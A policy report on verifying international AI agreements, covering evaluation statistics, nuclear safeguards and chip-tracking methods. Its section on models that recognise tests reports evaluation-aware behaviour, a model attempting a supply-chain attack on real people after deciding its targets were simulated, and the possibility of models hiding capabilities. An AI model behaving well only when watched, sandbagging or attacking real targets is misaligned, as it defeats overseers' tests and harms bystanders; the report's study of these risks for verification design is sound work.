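√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

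Statisticians usually want a gap of about twice the standard error, here 9.4 points, before they treat it as real. The institutes found a gap of 8 points, so their results do not show a real difference.

The results do not show that the institutes agree, either. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +17 points, so the second institute's set-up might produce much higher scores. Institutes can avoid finding a statistically significant difference by running very small tests. An agreement should therefore state the largest acceptable gap and require enough tasks to rule out a larger one. If that limit were 5 points, two institutes that both found a pass rate of exactly 64% would still need just over 700 tasks each.

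The institutes would need less testing if they both used the same tasks. If the model passed 20 of 200 shared tasks only at the second institute and 4 only at the first, the gap would still be 8 points, but the standard error would fall to about 2.4 points because task difficulty would no longer vary between the institutes. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the gap, and staff could examine the 24 tasks to find out what differed.

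By the same formula, the 23-point gap between Singapore and South Korea is about 2.6 standard errors, so the software probably made a difference. But the 60 runs were ten repeats of only six tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a seventh. The third joint exercise had 156 tasks per language, which gives a standard error of about 4 points for a pass rate of 40%, so many of the smaller gaps between languages could easily be due to chance.

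### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it detects signs of testing, every institute may get the same falsely reassuring result. Adding more tasks cannot fix this if the model still recognises the test.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. A model can consider this possibility without being sure of it, and could still behave exactly as it would with real users, but testers need some way to find out whether it does.

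In its own audits, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 43% is not comparable with the British 96%, which counts a much weaker reaction in different tests.

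The Network recommends that evaluators record any model output that refers to being tested, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real targets as simulated. During a British cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

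States should probably treat good and bad results differently. A model cannot easily fake the ability to break into a network, but it could hide that ability or behave well because it detects signs of a test. A government could therefore accept another country's bad result fairly readily, after checking the test for faults, but ask for more evidence before relying on a good one.

The evaluation group METR considered a wider range of evidence in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect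 a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, so other governments could not rely on it for long.

Using the same test everywhere could make it easier for models to recognize that they are being tested. If institutes use one set of tasks for years, developers may train on it, perhaps by accident, and models may learn what such tasks look like. Institutes could keep a large pool of tasks private, draw new ones for each model, and share them with one another so that their results stay comparable. They would have to trust one another not to leak the pool.

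### How chemicals and vehicles cross borders

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results or approvals from another. Chemicals regulators have used it since 1981 under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system. If a Japanese laboratory tests a pesticide by an OECD method and follows the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, a German regulator must accept the data and cannot make the company repeat the test. The principles require written procedures, trained staff, suitable equipment and records from which an inspector can reconstruct the study.

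Each country inspects its own laboratories and audits their studies, and officials from other countries periodically evaluate the inspection programme. Several countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, also take part. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year, largely because laboratories do not have to repeat tests. The German regulator has to accept the data but still decides for itself whether farmers may use the pesticide.

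Vehicle regulators go further and accept one another's approvals. Under a 1958 UN agreement, once the Dutch authority approves a headlamp under a UN regulation, every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval without retesting the headlamp. The Dutch authority must also check that the factory keeps making the headlamp to the approved design. If another country finds faulty headlamps, it can notify the Dutch authority and block sales until the manufacturer fixes the problem. Countries choose which regulations to apply, so they can start with a few. The United States and China have never joined this agreement, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, subject to government checks.

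Car regulators have also faced a product that could detect when it was being tested. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. European countries accepted one another's approvals of these cars, so a misleading result in one country allowed sales in the others. From 2017 the EU required additional tests on the road, using portable equipment. AI testers could similarly check how a model behaves in real use, but their job is harder because a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and without the kind of written instructions that investigators could find in Volkswagen's cars.

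### What AI testing lacks

AI institutes do not yet have an equivalent of the OECD's test methods. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should record and justify their choices, but the choices are often left to them. Two institutes could both follow the guidance and still get reading scores as different as those in the pilot.

There is also no international system for inspecting AI testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. That leaves out the work of government institutes, but the proposed body to accredit and fund evaluators would fill a real gap.

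More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that no frontier developer own these evaluators, restrict what they write or make their pay depend on what they find. The chemicals system is less strict about independence, since companies pay for most safety studies and sometimes run them in their own laboratories. Regulators accept the data because inspectors can reconstruct the work. For AI too, access to full records may matter at least as much as who pays the evaluator.

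Testers also need a right to see the product. A company cannot sell a pesticide in Germany if it withholds the required data. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), but the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later that year.

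A developer can change a model's weights, safeguards or tools overnight, and the old score may no longer apply, whereas a pesticide's active ingredient is the same substance in every country and every year. An agreement would have to specify the exact version each institute tested and which changes require a new test, much as vehicle authorities check that a factory still follows the approved design.

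The chemicals system is the more realistic template for now, because it would let governments share data and still make their own decisions. They could begin with narrow tests of capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, because these can be scored relatively objectively. A regulator in Nairobi could then accept Britain's scores and logs, add tests in Kiswahili, and decide for itself whether hospitals should use the AI model.

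## What do nuclear agreements show about checking compliance?

A German regulator that accepts Japanese pesticide data can assume that Japan is not trying to deceive it. A state that agreed to limit AI development could not safely assume this about its rivals, because one that cheated might gain a large lead. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and both supporters and opponents of an AI treaty cite the results.

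### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. He drew on the work of American experts who had concluded that inspectors alone could not police plants run by rival governments. Under the plan, no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

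The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A similar dispute over who moves first could easily arise with AI, since the leading country would want proof that inspections worked before it stopped its own work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids the dispute over vetoes by giving both the United States and China a veto, which makes the agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce.

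The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. States that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties, including the five that already had the bomb, to negotiate towards disarmament. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes access to nuclear power as a sort of compensation.

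Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, but so did American promises to defend allies and the high cost of a weapons programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons.

The treaty's promise of disarmament has achieved much less. All five recognised nuclear-armed states still have their weapons, and the treaty does not assign anyone to check their progress on disarming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections, covers only selected facilities in those five states, under voluntary agreements. This complicates proposals for an "IAEA for AI", which would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, two of the countries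 where the IAEA has the least authority.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to detect diversion, which means moving nuclear material from peaceful use into weapons. The IAEA reports that it made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

States first declare their nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Iran, for example, has declared 22 nuclear facilities. States also hand over each plant's design, and inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the drawings and has no unexplained pipes or rooms.

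The operator then keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of stock:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator measures only 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

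Inspectors can't watch every site all the time, so they put seals on containers and install cameras. A broken seal means someone may have opened a container, and the cameras record who came near it. If the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors can trust their earlier measurements without repeating them all. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". When inspectors return, they count and weigh items, send samples to a laboratory, and compare the operator's records with what they find.

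The International Atomic Energy Agency draws a conclusion about each state's compliance every year. If its 35-nation Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, although it can relax this goal for states that have a clean record and have given it wider access.

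The choice of 8 kg of plutonium is partly political. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the figures for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight, which would put plutonium at 1 kg.

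### The limits of accounting

Accounting works less well in plants that process plutonium in bulk, as a liquid or powder. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the error, and inspectors want a false alarm in only 5% of honest years, they must set the alarm at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. For a real loss to have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm, it must be another 132 kg above the threshold:

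3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this method to get an estimate of 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

More frequent stocktaking makes smaller losses detectable. With monthly inventories, about 667 kg would pass through the hypothetical plant between counts, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and the estimate ignores errors in measuring the stock itself.

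Real plants have had gaps of this size. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it apparently stuck to equipment. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group made the gap public, then spent $100 million to recover the plutonium and replace equipment. In 2003 Japan admitted that a reprocessing plant on the same site had built up a gap of 206 kg since 1977. It later said that all but 59 kg had gone into waste or decayed. At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months.

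Lyman complains that disputes dragged on for years because the IAEA was reluctant to treat an unexplained gap as a violation. He does not show that anyone stole plutonium in these cases. Supporters of safeguards can also point to the Sellafield leak, which the plant's accounting staff noticed before its safety instruments detected it. A thief would also have to get past cameras, seals and guards. An AI agreement could similarly combine several imperfect checks, provided that no single trick could defeat them all.

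### Iraq and North Korea

Accounting for declared material does little to reveal a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret uranium enrichment programme while the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) attributes the failure to rules that let the agency inspect only declared facilities, and only certain parts of those.

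In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol to fix weaknesses in its inspection system. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. They can also sample surfaces for tiny particles that may reveal work the state has not declared.

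The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements. The IAEA concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. According to the EU (2026), the number was still 75 for 2025, and evaluations were continuing for another 63 states. Continuing evaluations show how long it takes to establish that a country is hiding nothing, and are not a sign of guilt. Lyman notes that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not let the agency find every secret site.

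The failure in North Korea was different, because inspectors found a discrepancy soon after they arrived in 1992. Their samples did not match what the government had said about its plutonium. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. It then froze its programme under a deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed. The government expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) records that the agency has not been able to work there since the expulsion, except for a period between 2007 and 2009.

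Inspectors detected North Korea's non-compliance, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. The NPT also lets a party leave with three months' notice, so a state can acquire technology as a member and use it for weapons afterwards. The Scher draft seems designed to address this weakness, because it requires a state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before withdrawing. A government determined to cheat might ignore that duty, but its refusal would at least give others a clear warning.

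### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, which the agency says Iran has no right to do.

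Until the attacks, inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's declared stock. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts it at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and the agency had verified 432.9 kg of this. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026, they had been unable to check it for 17 months.

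Inspectors knew much less about undeclared activity. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no secret nuclear material until the protocol is back in use. No inspector has seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

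Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on a way to resume inspections in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the arrangement that November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran answered that monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Its foreign ministry promised to honour the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for as long as Iran remained a party (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). *Iran MPs debate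 possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) reported that members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty.

Sceptics can fairly conclude that inspections last only as long as the inspected state permits them. Supporters can reply that inspectors measured Iran's declared stock almost to the kilogram while they had access, and that nobody has found a better method since. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles around the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

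The strikes also show a risk in the Scher draft, which allows military attacks on data centres as a last resort. Bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but afterwards nobody outside Iran could verify where the uranium was. A government whose data centres were attacked could likewise move its surviving chips and refuse to let inspectors back in.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

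Some violations can be detected from abroad. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the vibrations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but its monitoring network has been running for years. About 300 stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

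Governments could therefore start building a monitoring system for AI before they finish a treaty. But the test-ban organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until its treaty is in force. AI also produces no signal as distinctive as an underground explosion. A large data centre can't easily hide how much electricity it uses, but that doesn't show whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

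New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, while covers hid the warheads' design. This was one way to solve Coe and Vaynman's problem of letting inspectors see enough but not too much. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The checks were technically sound, but they did not survive the collapse of relations between the two countries.

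The conventions on chemical and biological weapons show what difference inspectors make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague. Member states declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical factories. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

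The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, half a century after it took effect. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Cheating is hard to detect because a biological programme can start from a single vial and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker. Chemical weapons are easier to detect because an army needs tonnes of the agent and the factories are fairly conspicuous.

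Scher would copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's "challenge inspections", which let one state demand a search of a suspicious site in another. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of a search may have deterred some cheating, but states may also have held back because they feared a failed search or a demand to search their own sites in return.

### Is AI like nuclear material?

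*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds it plausible that checking compliance with AI treaties would have significant similarities to checking compliance with nuclear agreements. In both fields, inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, cope with well-funded opponents and track dual-use items across a whole country.

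The comparison with nuclear agreements is closest for AI chips. Scher estimates that roughly three factories make all the main processors for them, so an agency could count the chips as they left the factories. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much power as a town. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research describing computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

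Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in a processing plant, which is measured with a 1% error. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector who finds 99,984 chips where there should be 100,000 knows that 16 are missing.

But the error arises again when inspectors try to establish what the chips are doing. Suppose the operator of 100,000 H100s secretly used 1% of them for a banned training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those 1,000 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days, and an inspector who counted the chips would find none missing. Scher says methods for checking how chips are used are still at an early stage.

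*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect beforehand that an AI system will cause harm. Research into models' inner workings is not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

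The objection is weaker against the Scher draft, which limits a physical quantity, than against the conditional treaty, which requires someone to judge whether a model is dangerous. Negotiators may have to choose between a better limit and a cruder one that inspectors can check.

The IAEA has kept its significant quantities unchanged since at least 1980, despite criticism, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year. An AI agency, however, would have to keep lowering its compute thresholds as algorithms improved. Each cut would bring more companies under inspection and cost more money, and IAEA members have found that kind of change very difficult.

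Nuclear methods are much better suited to checking the training of a model than its spread, because a trained model can be copied. If Iran gave away half its enriched uranium, it would have half as much left, and material accounting could detect the loss. A developer whose weights leaked would still have the original, so the same method would not reveal the leak.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. The reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so a country can have nuclear electricity without holding weapon-grade material. Scher points out that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous. An AI version of the NPT bargain could offer poorer countries models below the frontier, but they might not think that a fair exchange for giving up the best ones.

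Scher also notes that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies develop AI. This matters less for safeguards than for arms control, because the IAEA already inspects civilian plants, including privately owned ones. A more serious difference is how much checking governments will tolerate. The 2023 paper on nuclear verification judged that states would accept less cost and intrusion in checks on AI because they gave AI security a lower priority, though it expected this might change as the risks grew more pressing. Nuclear inspections also became more intrusive after a scare, but slowly. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol six years after inspectors began to uncover Iraq's secret programme.

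## How could compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

The checks would depend on what states had promised. Under a limit on training, a state would have to show that nobody on its territory had trained a model with more compute than the agreement allowed. Under an agreement on common tests, it would have to show that a developer tested its model before release and that the model now in use is the one tested. A cooperative developer could prove both claims about testing with a few well-guarded computers, but to prove that no large training run took place, a state would have to account for nearly all of its AI chips.

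### Showing that nobody trained above the threshold

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state's declared chips were used as their owners say, and that the state does not have a large group of undeclared chips.

A register of chips would help with both. Each chip would get a unique number at the factory, and its owners would report every sale and move until it was destroyed. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories make them, but chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but might still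 be missing around a million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a cheap way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

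Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that answer customers' questions need to communicate much less. Taps on the network cables could copy a random sample of this traffic, and meters could record the chips' power use. Software has used signals like these to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

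A more exact method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, rerun them on their own chips and check whether they get nearly the same weights. If the declared work also accounts for almost all the time and power the developer's chips used, they had little capacity left for a secret run. Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

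People are another source of evidence. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them could report a violation, or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to ready, though it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Both methods would also become less useful as AI took over more of the work.

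### How many chips a banned run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip similar to the H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of this capacity. Over 90 days, one chip would perform:

10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The whole run would need 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹), or about 32,000 chips. With a tenth as many, it would take 900 days.

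Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, so 32,000 would draw about 32 megawatts. Satellite images reliably show data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment, unless someone has deliberately hidden them. According to a 2023 estimate, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres this large. Even if the true number is higher, inspectors could plausibly visit them all.

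A cluster of 3,200 chips would draw about 3.2 megawatts. In the study behind the 10-megawatt figure, software examining satellite images missed all four of the smaller sites in its sample, including one of 3.2 megawatts. But the owner of such a cluster would have to keep the project secret for two and a half years, which would give inspectors time to notice missing chips, interview staff or hear from a whistleblower. The model might also be obsolete by the time it was finished. An agreement can therefore work even if inspectors miss some chips, as long as those chips are too few to finish a banned training run quickly.

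If all 20.2 million frontier chips performed like H100s, the 32,000 needed for a hidden 90-day run would be about 0.16% of them. To rule out such a run through the register alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8% of the chips. About a million might remain untraced, enough for about 30 such runs at once, although they probably belong to many different owners.

Inspectors must also account accurately for how declared chips are used. If they cannot account for 5% of the chips, those chips could finish the run in about 580 days at a 100,000-chip data centre and in 90 days at a 640,000-chip one.

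More efficient training shortens these times. If efficiency tripled each year, 3,200 chips could match the original 10²⁶ FLOP model in 300 days when starting a year later, or in 100 days when starting two years later. Faster chips would cut the time further. An agreement could lower its threshold to compensate, but inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites, and an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts.

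A developer could also divide the run among several places. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each could finish in about 90 days if the connections between them slowed training only slightly, and each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though the largest models have hundreds of times as many. But dividing a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and more people would probably know about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres.

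### Showing that a developer tested the model

An inspector needs to know which model the developer tested, when, how and with what result. A cryptographic fingerprint can identify the model. The developer runs the file of weights through a standard formula, called a hash function, to produce the fingerprint, a short string that is often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights, so the developer can share the fingerprint with a rival government without revealing the model. If an AI safety institute publishes the fingerprint with a dated test result, anyone can see whether the test came before the release.

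A company that tests its own model could report false results, but it may not want to give its weights to a foreign institute for testing. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, could let the institute check that the test was genuine. Both sides first approve a program. The company then supplies its encrypted weights and the institute its encrypted questions, and the chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data. The chip outputs only the result, perhaps just a pass or a fail, with a digital signature showing that the approved program produced it.

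Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They expect a determined attacker could defeat the existing versions. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the feature did not yet work across several AI chips at once. That would exclude many large models, such as Kimi K3, which needs 18 H100 chips just to hold its weights.

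Even a genuine test result proves little if the test is poor. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that evaluators might catch up with AI capabilities if an agreement slowed development.

### Showing that the released model is the one tested

Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of an open-weight model and compare it with the one on the test record. But many leading models run only on the company's servers, and customers see just the answers. A company could submit a cautious model for testing and then serve a more dangerous one, or update the model without reporting it.

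The servers could keep a signed record of each answer, with the fingerprint of the model that produced it. A limited open-source version already exists. To forge a record, someone would have to defeat the chip's security, which is quite possible. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant features.

Inspectors could check whether a company is using the tested model by rerunning a sample of prompts on that model and comparing the answers. If the company had used a different model for 1% of its answers, the chance of catching at least one substitution in 300 randomly chosen answers would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that inspectors recognise every substitution in the sample, which may be hard because chips can round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest answer may not come out exactly the same twice.

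Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds these tools, so it has an interest in promoting them. One rack is a very small trial for a system that might have to cover hundreds of thousands of chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a similar testbed on H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its results, including failures.

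A random sample is useful only if it is drawn from all the servers. Inspectors could check this by using the product as ordinary customers and then asking the company for the records of their own conversations. This check would not work for a model that the company uses only internally, so inspectors would again need a full account of the chips.

A fingerprint of a model's weights is a rough guide to whether the model needs a new test. Compressing the weights changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically, but removing a safety filter does not. Developers should therefore also submit fingerprints of the filters, instructions and tools.

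### What the methods would cost and how long they would take

How soon verification equipment could be in use depends largely on whether it is part of the AI chip or separate from it. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that engineers could develop and install separate devices fairly quickly, because these do not need the most advanced manufacturing and rival states can inspect them more easily.

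| Method | Readiness | Estimated cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centre inspections** | Usable now | Need many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring (Ansari) |
| **Power monitoring** | Usable now for large sites | Data centres already meter their power (Ansari) |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Usable now, with uncertain results | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| **Chip register** | Near-term | Fewer than two dozen advanced chip factories to cover in 2023 (Ansari) |
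| **Location checks** | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years (Ansari) |
| **Network taps and sensors** | Pilots under way | Perhaps several months for the first devices (Harack and colleagues); possibly millions of devices in all (Baker and colleagues) |
| **Tamper-resistant counters in new chips** | Need research | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
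| **Records signed by chips** | Limited versions exist | $120 billion if 4 million insecure chips needed replacing (Baker and colleagues) |

The $120 billion is the price of 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, and states would not have to pay it if existing chips proved secure enough. Research funding has been far smaller, with one programme for tamper-proof monitoring devices receiving $4.1 million in 2024. Funding might increase, since Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development.

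Some of the work could begin without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) identifies checks that governments could introduce in about a year to enforce export controls, but it assesses their costs only qualitatively.

Hiring inspectors could also be difficult. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million. High costs could even make an agreement impossible. In Gan's example, if the cost of monitoring doubles, a joint pause is not worthwhile from the first day.

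### Are existing methods enough?

Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect current methods to be enough for chips that inspectors already know about. Like the draft treaty, their argument relies on shutting down chips as a last resort when inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. This would stop a banned run, but also any hospital software on the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider undiscovered chips the weakest point of any agreement, and shutdowns would not reach them.

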